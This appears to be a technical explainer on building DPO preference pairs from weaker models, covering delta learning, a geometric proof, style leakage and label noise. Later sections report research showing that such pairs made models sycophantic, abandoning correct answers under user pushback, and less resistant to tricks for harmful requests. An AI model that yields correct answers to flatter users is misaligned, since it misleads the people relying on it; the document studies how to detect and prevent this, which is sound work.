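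The average also obscures how strong the "weak" model was on some benchmarks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 63.1 on MATH, twice the policy's 31.2, so the MATH gain is little evidence of learning from weaker responses. The IFEval result is better evidence, because training raised the policy from 71.3 to 78.6 even though the chosen model scored only 64.0. The clearest evidence comes from the smallest pair, where preferring Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's responses to those of the 0.5-billion-parameter model raised the policy's average by 2.1 points, although the 1.5B model was 11.4 points worse than the policy on average.

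One training pair illustrates a useful difference between responses. The problem is to find how many of 30 cupcakes are left after each person present in a class gets one. The larger model counts 24 students, a teacher and an aide, and correctly answers 4. The smaller model follows the same steps but leaves out the two adults and answers 6. In other pairs, the chosen response gives more detail or explains an answer that the rejected one only states.

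Model size was a fairly good preference label. GPT-4o's labels matched it on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average score of 62.9. The weak pairs also improved another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for its original preference data.

Two models can have a positive delta in general quality but a negative one in a particular skill. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct is better than the 1.5-billion-parameter version on average, but it is easier to trick into answering harmful requests. It averaged 57.6 on three tests of resistance to such tricks, while the smaller model averaged 71.1. After training on pairs from these two models, the policy's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts probably explain part of the fall. Before generating data, a team can compare its two source models on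 each skill that matters to see whether the generally weaker model is better at any of them.

### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues next built 21 datasets, one for every possible pair among seven Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and each dataset's delta was the difference between its two models' average scores. The policy's performance improved as the delta grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve, which helps explain why they had no advantage. Their chosen responses averaged 4.44, against 3.98 for those of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but both datasets had deltas above that level.

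The 0.55 figure depends on GPT-4o's scale, the Tülu prompts and this starting model. A team using another judge would have to find its own plateau.

Three of the 21 datasets did not fit the curve. Pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than their delta predicted. Geng and colleagues suspect that these responses were too far below the policy's level. The evidence for this limit comes from one dataset, because the family has only one smaller model to pair with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

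The other two exceptions, training on 72B-over-32B and 72B-over-14B pairs, made the policy worse. In these runs, the likelihood of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, an extreme form of likelihood displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both responses are much better than the policy's own, lowering their likelihood teaches the policy to avoid good behaviour, which would mean that a strong rejected response can do more harm than a weak chosen one.

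In the same experiments, SFT helped only when the responses came from models stronger than the policy, and it helped more as those models got stronger. For DPO, raising the quality of the chosen responses beyond about the policy's own level helped little. DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the policy more than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter model. However, the policy had already been through SFT on strong data, which may have limited the gains from more SFT.

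Weak pairs can also help a model that reasons at length before answering. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on pairs from two small reasoning models, s1-7B and s1-3B, without checking any answers. In mathematics, this worked about as well as DPO on responses from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, where a program chose the correct ones. SFT on the s1-7B responses made Nemotron-8B worse.

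Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Performance barely improved further in mathematics, the subject of the training prompts, but it did in science and coding, so the gains did not plateau on every task. The experiment raises the chosen quality and the delta together, so it cannot show which one helped.

In another test, which complicates the hypothesis, Lee and colleagues took pairs from a single model and sorted them by whether each final answer was correct. All four combinations of correct and incorrect answers raised the policy's mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the incorrect answer was preferred to the correct one. They conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. The result could equally mean that part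 of the gain has little to do with which response is better.

### The geometry of two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts points into two classes. Each input $x$ is a random point in $d$-dimensional space. An arrow $\theta^*$ represents the true rule, and a point's class depends on which side of the plane perpendicular to $\theta^*$ it is on. Each model is also an arrow. Its error rate is its angle from $\theta^*$ divided by 180°, so a model at 36° is right 80% of the time.

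Two teachers label each point, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the two halves of the update cancel and the student does not move. When they disagree, the student moves towards the better teacher's answer. Averaged over many points, the movement is proportional to

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

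where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. Each teacher's arrow has a part along $\theta^*$ and a part at right angles to it, which represents its errors. The better teacher has the larger part along $\theta^*$. Subtracting the worse teacher therefore always leaves something that points towards the true rule, however poor both teachers are.

The errors do not disappear, and they can still turn the student the wrong way. The student's first steps improve it if

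$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0, e_v \rangle > 0$$

Here $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. The vectors $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the components of the student (scaled to length one) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The first term is the useful signal. The second term does harm when the teachers' errors align with the student's, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

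For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, the first term is 0.096. If the directions of the errors are random, the second term has a typical size of 0.42 in three dimensions and 0.013 in 2,001. Geng and colleagues show that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

The improvement can be very small, though. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2% and falls back to 80% after about twice as much movement as it took to reach the peak. With endless training, the student ends up pointing along $v$ and is right 57% of the time, worse than either teacher. The theorem shows that the first steps go in the right direction, but keeping the gain depends on stopping in time.

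The proof makes several assumptions:

- The inputs follow a symmetric normal distribution, and a linear rule classifies them perfectly.
- The teachers' errors have no special relation to the student's.
- The loss is the plain difference between two log-likelihoods. It has no reference model and, unlike DPO, does not give less weight to pairs that the student already orders correctly.
- Training stops at a point that depends on $\kappa$, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true rule.

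The second assumption is the hardest to accept for language models, which probably share many errors because they learn from much of the same text. An error that both teachers share equally cancels out, which may be one advantage of choosing both teachers from the same family. But if the student shares an error with the better teacher and not with the worse one, training strengthens that error.

### Evidence for better chosen responses

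Researchers had linked DPO's results to data quality before the delta learning work. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024) and two other papers as evidence that DPO is more sensitive to data quality than PPO. Its own emphasis on the chosen responses seems to contradict Geng and colleagues.

The two studies used the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst. With UltraFeedback prompts, when the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected response from second best to worst raised the AlpacaEval score only from 33.6 to 36.5. When the rejected response was always the worst, changing the chosen response from second worst to best raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5.

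The second comparison also widens the delta, so it cannot separate the two causes. Another experiment controlled them better. The scores and gaps below come from the reward model. Zero has no special meaning on its scale, and higher scores are better, so −2.98 is better than −6.59.

| Average score of chosen responses | Average gap to rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU (knowledge) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
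| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 78.0 |

Making the gap between chosen and rejected responses much wider, while keeping the chosen responses identical, added 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. Using better chosen responses while holding the gap at about 3.5 added 8.7 points. This is good evidence that the quality of the chosen responses matters independently of the gap.

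### Can both findings be true?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also contains a theorem that seems to put a ceiling on DPO. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The team infers that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve. For example, when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to $\pi_c$, so the policy can only match the chosen responses.

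That ceiling disappears when the rejected responses are worse than the reference model's. Suppose the number of bold sections follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with a mean of 3 in chosen responses, 2 in rejected ones and 5.9 in the reference model's. Each extra section then multiplies the ratio $\pi_c/\pi_r$ by 1.5, and the best policy has a mean of $5.9 \times 1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 8.9 sections for $\beta = 1$ and about 340 for $\beta = 0.1$. If the rejected responses came from the reference model instead, the mean for $\beta = 1$ would fall to 3. The formula thus allows both the gain beyond the chosen response and the runaway growth that Geng and colleagues observed.

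A second theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* has a similar limit. It covers training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates the rejected ones. When $\beta$ is small, every pair has a weight close to one half. The updates that lower the likelihood of the policy's own samples then average out to almost nothing, because lowering all of them in proportion to how often they occur leaves the distribution unchanged. Training is therefore close to SFT on the chosen responses. The experimental results are consistent with this, with AlpacaEval scores of 37.6 for this kind of DPO and 35.8 for SFT. In delta learning, a weaker model generates the rejected responses, so the updates do not cancel, and DPO can help where SFT does harm.

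The two studies' results overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that widening the delta between chosen and rejected responses helps little once the difference is clear. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also found that training on pairs with poor chosen responses can improve a model. Preferring the second-worst UltraFeedback response to the worst raised AlpacaEval from 12.7 to 25.8 and TruthfulQA from 46.8 to 56.1. The chosen responses may not have been worse than the policy's own, so this does not directly test delta learning. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the same kind of pair lowered IFEval from 74.3 to 66.5.

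Studies disagree on whether it helps to use chosen responses that are better than the policy's own. Geng and colleagues found little further gain, averaged over 11 benchmarks, whereas *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found continued gains, largest on AlpacaEval. The studies also varied quality differently: Geng and colleagues switched to a larger model, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* selected individual responses that a reward model scored highly, which may favour the style that AlpacaEval's judge also rewards. An experiment could settle the question by holding the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses fixed while raising the chosen responses from below the policy's level to well above it.

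### How Olmo 3 used the idea

The Allen Institute for AI used delta learning in the full training recipe described in *Olmo 3* (2025). It trained its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, on pairs with a chosen response from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. It filtered the chosen responses but not the rejected ones, reasoning that a mistake in a rejected response can sharpen the contrast.

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter development model, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average score over ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The chosen responses came from Qwen3-32B, which scored 83.2, so SFT can fail even when the responses come from a stronger model. The developers suspect that the policy had already seen better data during its earlier SFT. DPO's gains were uneven. The score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to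 66.3, but IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

DPO also gave later reinforcement learning a better starting point. The average was 71.9 when reinforcement learning directly followed SFT and 74.1 when DPO came between them, although each figure comes from a single run.

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the developers combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. Their first judged dataset used a newer judge and stronger source models than OLMo 2's had, but average performance did not improve. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, leaving too little contrast within pairs. They then included responses from weak models in every set and used the worst response in each set as the rejected one.

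| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 preference data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| New judged pairs | 55.4 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| New judged pairs, with weak models added | 56.3 | 44.4 | 57.8 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Pairs labelled by model size | 57.6 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
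| Size-labelled and judged pairs together | 60.4 | 49.8 | 61.7 |

These results suggest that both sides of the argument about chosen quality could be right. Stronger source models and a newer judge raised AlpacaEval by 12 points but lowered the average of the other eight benchmarks. Making the rejected responses worse restored that average but did not improve AlpacaEval. Chat quality may depend more on how good the chosen responses are, and other skills more on the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. The controlled experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* fit only the first half of this explanation, because widening the gap barely changed MMLU or GSM8K scores.

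Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best average score, but most of its lead over size-labelled pairs alone came from one benchmark. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the combination scored 66.9 and size-labelled pairs scored 49.5. Without that benchmark, the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to about 1.0.

The final datasets cover a wide range of prompts:

| Type of prompt | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
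|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 65,314 | 72,465 |
| Mathematics | 19,370 | 27,089 |
| Coding | 23,384 | 41,647 |
| Safety | 11,881 | 26,671 |
| Science | 21,276 | 35,008 |
| Multilingual | 4,078 | 6,523 |
| Conversations with several turns | – | 10,000 |
| UltraFeedback and DaringAnteater | 33,867 | 23,181 |
| Other | 20,830 | 17,338 |
| Total | 200,000 | 259,922 |

The developers chose this mix by trial and error, because adding more prompts of one type did not reliably improve the matching skill. Adding coding prompts, for example, lowered the coding scores. The developers compared nine hand-designed mixes and a nearly uniform random sample, and kept the best.

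They also tuned the amount of data. Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic puzzle test stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and more training could lower them, but AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point. Geng and colleagues likewise found that training on part of their dataset usually worked slightly better than training on all of it. Both findings fit the geometric argument that moving in the right direction helps only up to a point.

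Later work has found cases where such pairs fail. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that pairs from only two models consistently did worse than data from many models. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a case where training on pairs that favoured a 7B model's responses over a 3B model's made a stronger search model worse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that pairs labelled by model size can also make a model more likely to agree with whatever the user believes.

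## What pairs teach besides quality

In datasets built from two fixed models, the larger model's response is always chosen. Training on these pairs rewards better answers, but it equally rewards the larger model's usual length, formatting and any other habit the smaller model lacks. Unlike the bias of raters who reward agreement, this problem can arise without any rater and even when every label is correct.

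To see why, suppose that a simplified policy's log-probability for a response is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the answer is correct and whether it contains a bulleted list. Before the first DPO update, every pair has a margin of zero and counts equally. The update therefore changes the weight of each feature $f$ in proportion to $\mathbb{E}[f(y_c) - f(y_r)]$, the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If 80% of chosen and 60% of rejected responses are correct, while 90% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses contain a list, the update increases the weight on lists 3.5 times as much as the weight on correctness.

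Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, also describe a less obvious way that pairs can teach a policy about length. Even if chosen responses are no longer than rejected ones on average, the policy still puts some weight on length when differences in length and quality are correlated across pairs. Both effects depend on how the pairs are distributed, so collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove them.

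### How well one feature predicts the label

Curci and colleagues calculate how large the problem is when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a good preference pair, lists this setup as one of three common ways to build a dataset.

Suppose that someone tries to identify the chosen response by looking only for a bulleted list. They pick the response that has one, and toss a coin if both or neither do. If the chosen model uses lists at a rate of $p_c$ and the rejected model at a rate of $p_r$, the share of correct guesses is

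$$A = p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p_c p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_c - p_r)$$

If lists appear in 90% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones, only the chosen response has a list in 72% of pairs, and the guess is right in all of them. In another 26%, both or neither have one, and a coin flip is right half the time, which brings the total to 72% + 13% = 85%. Correctness rates of 0.8 and 0.6 give only 60%, so in this example a list predicts the label much better than correctness does. If the rejected model uses lists more often, the absence of a list predicts the chosen response, so the formula uses the absolute value of the gap.

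The formula does not require Curci and colleagues' assumption that the two models write independently. The share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, minus the share in which only the rejected one does, always equals $p_c - p_r$.

An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. Suppose the two models use lists at rates of 0.9 and 0.2 on mathematics prompts, but 0.2 and 0.9 on an equal number of chat prompts. Both models use lists 55% of the time overall, so the gap is zero and the feature looks harmless. But within each type of prompt, list use predicts the label 85% of the time, and the policy can distinguish mathematics from chat.

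Drawing responses from a pool of models replaces the fixed gap with an average over many pairs of models. If half the pairs have rates of 0.9 and 0.2 and the other half 0.3 and 0.8, the average gap is 0.1 and the accuracy falls to 55%. This helps only if the models vary within each type of prompt. A pool also can't remove the gap in a feature that correlates with quality across models, as length does if stronger models usually write longer answers.

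### Results on a 1-billion-parameter model

Curci and colleagues tested the effect with the preference dataset made for OLMo2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI. Many models had written the original responses, which a language-model judge had ranked. The team kept the prompts, replaced the responses with those of one pair of models at a time, and trained the SFT version of OLMo2-1B on each resulting dataset. The scores below are averages over IFEval, TruthfulQA, MATH-500 and GSM8K. The SFT model averaged 38.75 before this training.

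| Source of the responses | Change in average score | Pairs in which the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Original mixed data | +4.80 | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +0.67 | 81% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +0.46 | 82% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | −0.44 | 44% |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | −0.53 | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | −0.88 | 48% |
| Average of the five single pairs | −0.14 | – |

Length doesn't explain these results. The OLMo 2 pairs have almost no length bias, yet they gave worse results than the Qwen3 pairs, in which the chosen response is usually longer. The team also used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the response's length.

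Formatting is a better candidate. On GSM8K questions, the team recorded 11 style features of each response, including bold text, lists and the markers around the final answer, and trained a simple classifier to separate chosen from rejected responses. The classifier ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one of the OLMo 2 pairs, and 100% of the time for another pair picked to show how extreme the effect can be. Chance is 50%.

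During training, policies also ranked the single-pair data about 27% more accurately than the original data, without a matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues took this as a sign that the policies were exploiting style. However, the wide quality gap between responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model would also make them easier to rank. The team did not change the style features and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the failure is indirect.

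### Adding more generators

To test whether variety helps without a judge, the team built two larger mixes and trained four other models on them, but not OLMo2-1B. In one mix, three large models wrote the chosen responses and four smaller ones wrote the rejected responses. In the other, the team sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a coding test, and always preferred the response from the higher tier. The table shows the change in average score across seven benchmarks.

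| Model trained | Average single pair | Seven models, labelled by size | Nine models, labelled by tier | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

For the three smaller models, the nine-model mix closed between 16% and 39% of the gap to the original data. Most of that gain came from IFEval. Without it, Qwen1.5-4B-Chat did worse with nine models than with single pairs. Because IFEval scores helped decide which models wrote the chosen responses, the mix may simply have favoured models that follow instructions well. The seven-model mix avoids this problem, but it improved on single pairs by at most 0.4 points. Variety probably helps, but it accounts for only part of the original data's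 advantage. The judge's comparisons of individual responses may account for much of the rest.

### Why did similar data work for larger models?

These results conflict with the delta learning experiments, in which single-pair data matched or beat judged data from much stronger models. The setups differ in several ways:

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained | Two SFT models with 7 and 8 billion parameters | One 1-billion-parameter SFT model and six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion |
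| Best-known pair | Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
| Length | Chosen responses shorter on average | Chosen responses usually longer, except in the OLMo 2 pairs |
| Training | About 3,100 to 8,300 updates of 32 pairs | 1,000 updates of 128 pairs |
| Choice of settings | Best checkpoint for each dataset, and best of five seeds for the top result | Scores on separate validation tasks |

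The choice of benchmarks can't explain the conflict, because on the same four skills tested with OLMo2-1B, Geng and colleagues' best weak pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score by about 9 points and OLMo-2-7B-SFT's by about 6. The choice of generators alone can't explain it either, because pairs that prefer Qwen3 32B's responses to Qwen3 0.6B's worked well for Olmo 3 but added only 0.67 points to OLMo2-1B.

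More plausibly, some rejected responses were too good for the model being trained. Geng and colleagues took their rejected responses from a model that scored 11 points below the policy on average. For OLMo2-1B, the rejected responses in the OLMo 2 pairs came from the finished version of the same model, which scores 67.5 on GSM8K against the SFT version's 51.9. Those in the Gemma 2 pair came from a model that scores 79.5. All three of these pairs lowered its average score, while the pairs that rejected Qwen3-0.6B's responses raised it slightly. Geng and colleagues saw a similar failure when both responses were much better than the policy's own. But this explanation doesn't account for the small gains from the Qwen3 pairs, or for the 0.80-point gain that the Gemma 2 pair gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was larger than the gain from any of the other four pairs or the original data.

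The larger models in the study also had less to gain. All three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were already tuned for chat, and even the original data improved them by only 0.5 to 1.8 points. But prior tuning doesn't always prevent gains. Lee and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reasoning model improved on single-pair data.

Learning rates may matter too. Curci and colleagues found that a rate of $10^{-6}$ often did serious damage with single-pair data, so they tried rates as low as $10^{-8}$. The Olmo 3 recipe used $10^{-6}$ on a 7-billion-parameter model without such damage. Training 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter SFT models from one family on the same pairs, for the same number of updates, would show how much of the conflict comes from model size.

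### Sycophancy from data without sycophantic examples

A policy with good benchmark scores may have learned more than quality. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues tested whether models abandon correct answers when a user objects. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models in the study could answer, and followed each answer with 11 different objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook contradicts the answer. A model's sycophantic agreement rate is the share of correct answers that it changes to wrong ones.

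OLMo-3-7B had a rate of 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. Later reinforcement learning left it at 33%.

The DPO data showed no obvious preference for sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples had several turns. A search found just 11 conversations in which the user corrected a fact, and none contained sycophantic agreement. A language-model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time.

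The source of the responses was a much better predictor. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, changing which teacher models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The table gives some of the results.

| Chosen teacher and its rate | Rejected teacher and its rate | Ratio | Rate of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | 22.5 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | Qwen3-14B, 5.3% | 2.6 | 15.8% |
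| Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | Qwen3-4B, 6.7% | 2.0 | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 44.9% | Llama-3.2-1B, 24.2% | 1.9 | 22.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B, 27.1% | OLMo-2-7B, 46.4% | 0.6 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6% | Qwen3-32B, 13.6% | 0.04 | 0.6% |

The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates correlated strongly with the trained model's rate ($R^2 = 0.76$). A ratio makes sense because DPO rewards whatever is more probable under the chosen teacher than under the rejected one. The trained model can therefore become far more sycophantic than either teacher, much as training a model to prefer responses with three bold sections over those with two led it to produce 81.

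Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio could reflect a larger difference in ability. The OLMo 2 teachers help separate sycophancy from ability because the larger one is less sycophantic. Training a model to prefer the larger teacher's responses left its sycophancy rate about the same, while training it to prefer the smaller teacher's responses raised the rate to 17.9%.

Another control is to reverse the labels on the Qwen3 pairs. Blank and colleagues report a rate of 35% with the original labels (38.1% in their detailed results) and 0.6% with the reversed ones. But reversal also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 56.3% to 39.3%, so it is not a remedy. Many of the reversed model's answers no longer contained a readable choice.

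The rise in sycophancy depends on how the user objects. When the objection named a wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO barely changed that. DPO made the model give in more often when the objection offered no alternative answer. Qwen3-0.6B gave in to only 0.6% of those objections but to 59.1% of the ones that named an option, so the lower rate may come partly from trouble finding a new answer. If so, the DPO model may have learned to act on criticism, which is helpful when the user is right. The test can't measure that benefit because it uses only answers that were correct at first.

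### Other losses and attempts at filtering

Six other contrastive losses, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, produced rates from 32% to 45%. For two of them, over a quarter of the second answers had no readable choice, so those figures are less certain. SFT on the chosen responses alone produced a rate of 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Most of the effect therefore depends on the contrast with the rejected responses, and switching to another contrastive loss is unlikely to solve the problem.

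Blank and colleagues then tried to find the responsible pairs. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, and ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two responses matched that change. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs, out of about 260,000, did not reduce sycophancy. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

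They also tried the opposite, selecting the 25,000 pairs that should increase sycophancy most. They scored each pair by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. With the standard Olmo 3 settings, training on these pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs.

The number of pairs mattered more than which ones the team used. Random samples of 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and 75,000 single-pair examples gave rates of 14%, 18%, 27% and 31%. A small tendency spread over most of the dataset would produce this pattern and explain why reading individual pairs reveals nothing wrong. The result might not extend to much larger models, since all the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

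### Checks to run before training

A style-only classifier can show how easily a policy could learn the labels without learning quality:

1. Record surface features of each response, such as its length, lists, bold text, headings, answer markers and common opening phrases.
2. Compare how often each feature appears in chosen and rejected responses, separately for mathematics, code and chat. For features that are simply present or absent, half plus half the gap gives the accuracy of that clue alone.
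3. Train a simple classifier on all the features together, keeping both responses to a prompt in the same split of the data.
4. Run the same classifier on a preference dataset that has already worked, and compare the scores.

The last step is needed because there is no established threshold. Some separation is legitimate, since better answers may need more structure. A near-perfect score on features nobody cares about is a reason to regenerate the responses, with the same formatting instructions for both models.

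If one feature still stands out, a team can add ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in that feature. Labeling each tie at random teaches the policy to give both responses the same reward. Moya and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen ties can help a lot. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to recommend hotels. Irrelevant details such as the building's age were correlated with better hotels in the training data but with worse ones in the test. Adding 500 randomly chosen ties gave 74.6% test accuracy, while adding the 500 ties on which the original policy's rewards differed most gave 92.1%.

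*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead always labels ties against the style that the other pairs favour, and weights these ties so that the average style difference is zero when training starts. This doesn't remove the effect of a correlation between style and quality. Both methods also require a feature that someone can change without changing the answer's quality, so they are of little use against a trait that no single response displays.

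For those traits, the team has to test the teacher models. The earlier advice to compare the two source models skill by skill also applies to sycophancy, needless refusals and other unwanted behaviour. The risk rises with the ratio of the chosen model's rate of an unwanted behaviour to the rejected model's, even if both rates look low. The ratio does not explain all the variation, so it is sensible to also do a pilot run on about 20,000 pairs and repeat the tests on the trained policy.

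Generating responses with a varied set of models gives some protection against teaching traits that nobody thought to measure. Each model should write responses to every type of prompt, and as many models as possible should appear on both the chosen and the rejected side. Training on the judged half of the Olmo 3 data, which drew on 23 models, raised sycophancy to 21%, compared with 38% for the single-pair half. Tülu-3-8B's original mixed data lowered its sycophancy rate from 11% to 7%, whereas pairing chosen responses from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B on the same prompts raised it to 27%.

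## Labelling responses when the judge makes mistakes

Preference pairs can teach unwanted traits even when every label is correct, and wrong labels add a second problem. Random errors partly cancel over many pairs, but systematic errors do not, because they consistently favour or penalise some feature of the responses.

### What each kind of error does to the signal

Suppose careful raters would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If one label in five then flips at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. A still has the higher implied reward, but the gap falls by about half, to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

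In general, if the true preference is $p$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flips, the recorded preference $\tilde p$ satisfies

$$\tilde p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The labels still favour the better response on average as long as fewer than half of them are flipped, and more data can make up for the weaker signal. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the number needed to establish which response is better grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. That is 2.8 times as many labels at 20% flips as with none, and 25 times as many at 40%.

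Now suppose that on some prompts every rater treats the longer response as if its reward were 1 higher. The table shows how often the shorter response wins when it is truly better.

| True advantage of the shorter response | No errors | 20% random flips | Bias of 1 towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 74% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 38% |

This bias does slightly less damage than the random flips when the shorter response is much better. But when the shorter response is only a little better, the bias reverses the result, and the policy learns to write the longer, worse answer on those prompts. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same raters would only give a more precise estimate of 38%. Labels based on model size fail in the same way on any skill where the smaller model is better.

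A preference for length appears in real data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always preferring the longer response reproduces about 57% of human labels in two large datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Some of those longer responses were surely better, so the 57% is not an error rate. The paper also cites evidence that two methods of suppressing length made preference predictions less accurate overall and more than doubled the failures on prompts where raters favoured the longer response.

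Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, tested how strongly a model trained with DPO would pick up a bias they had added to the preference labels. They ended each UltraFeedback response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who favoured certain names by about 1.0 in log-odds on average. An annotator with a bias of that size picks the response with the favoured name in 73% of pairs of equal quality. The starting policy used favoured and other names equally often, but after DPO it used favoured names 96% of the time.

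The amplification depends on the KL penalty's weight, $\beta$. If the policy fully learns a shared bias of size $c$, its odds of showing the favoured feature rise by a factor of $e^{c/\beta}$. With $c = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a moderate bias in the labels can make the feature almost certain to appear in the output.

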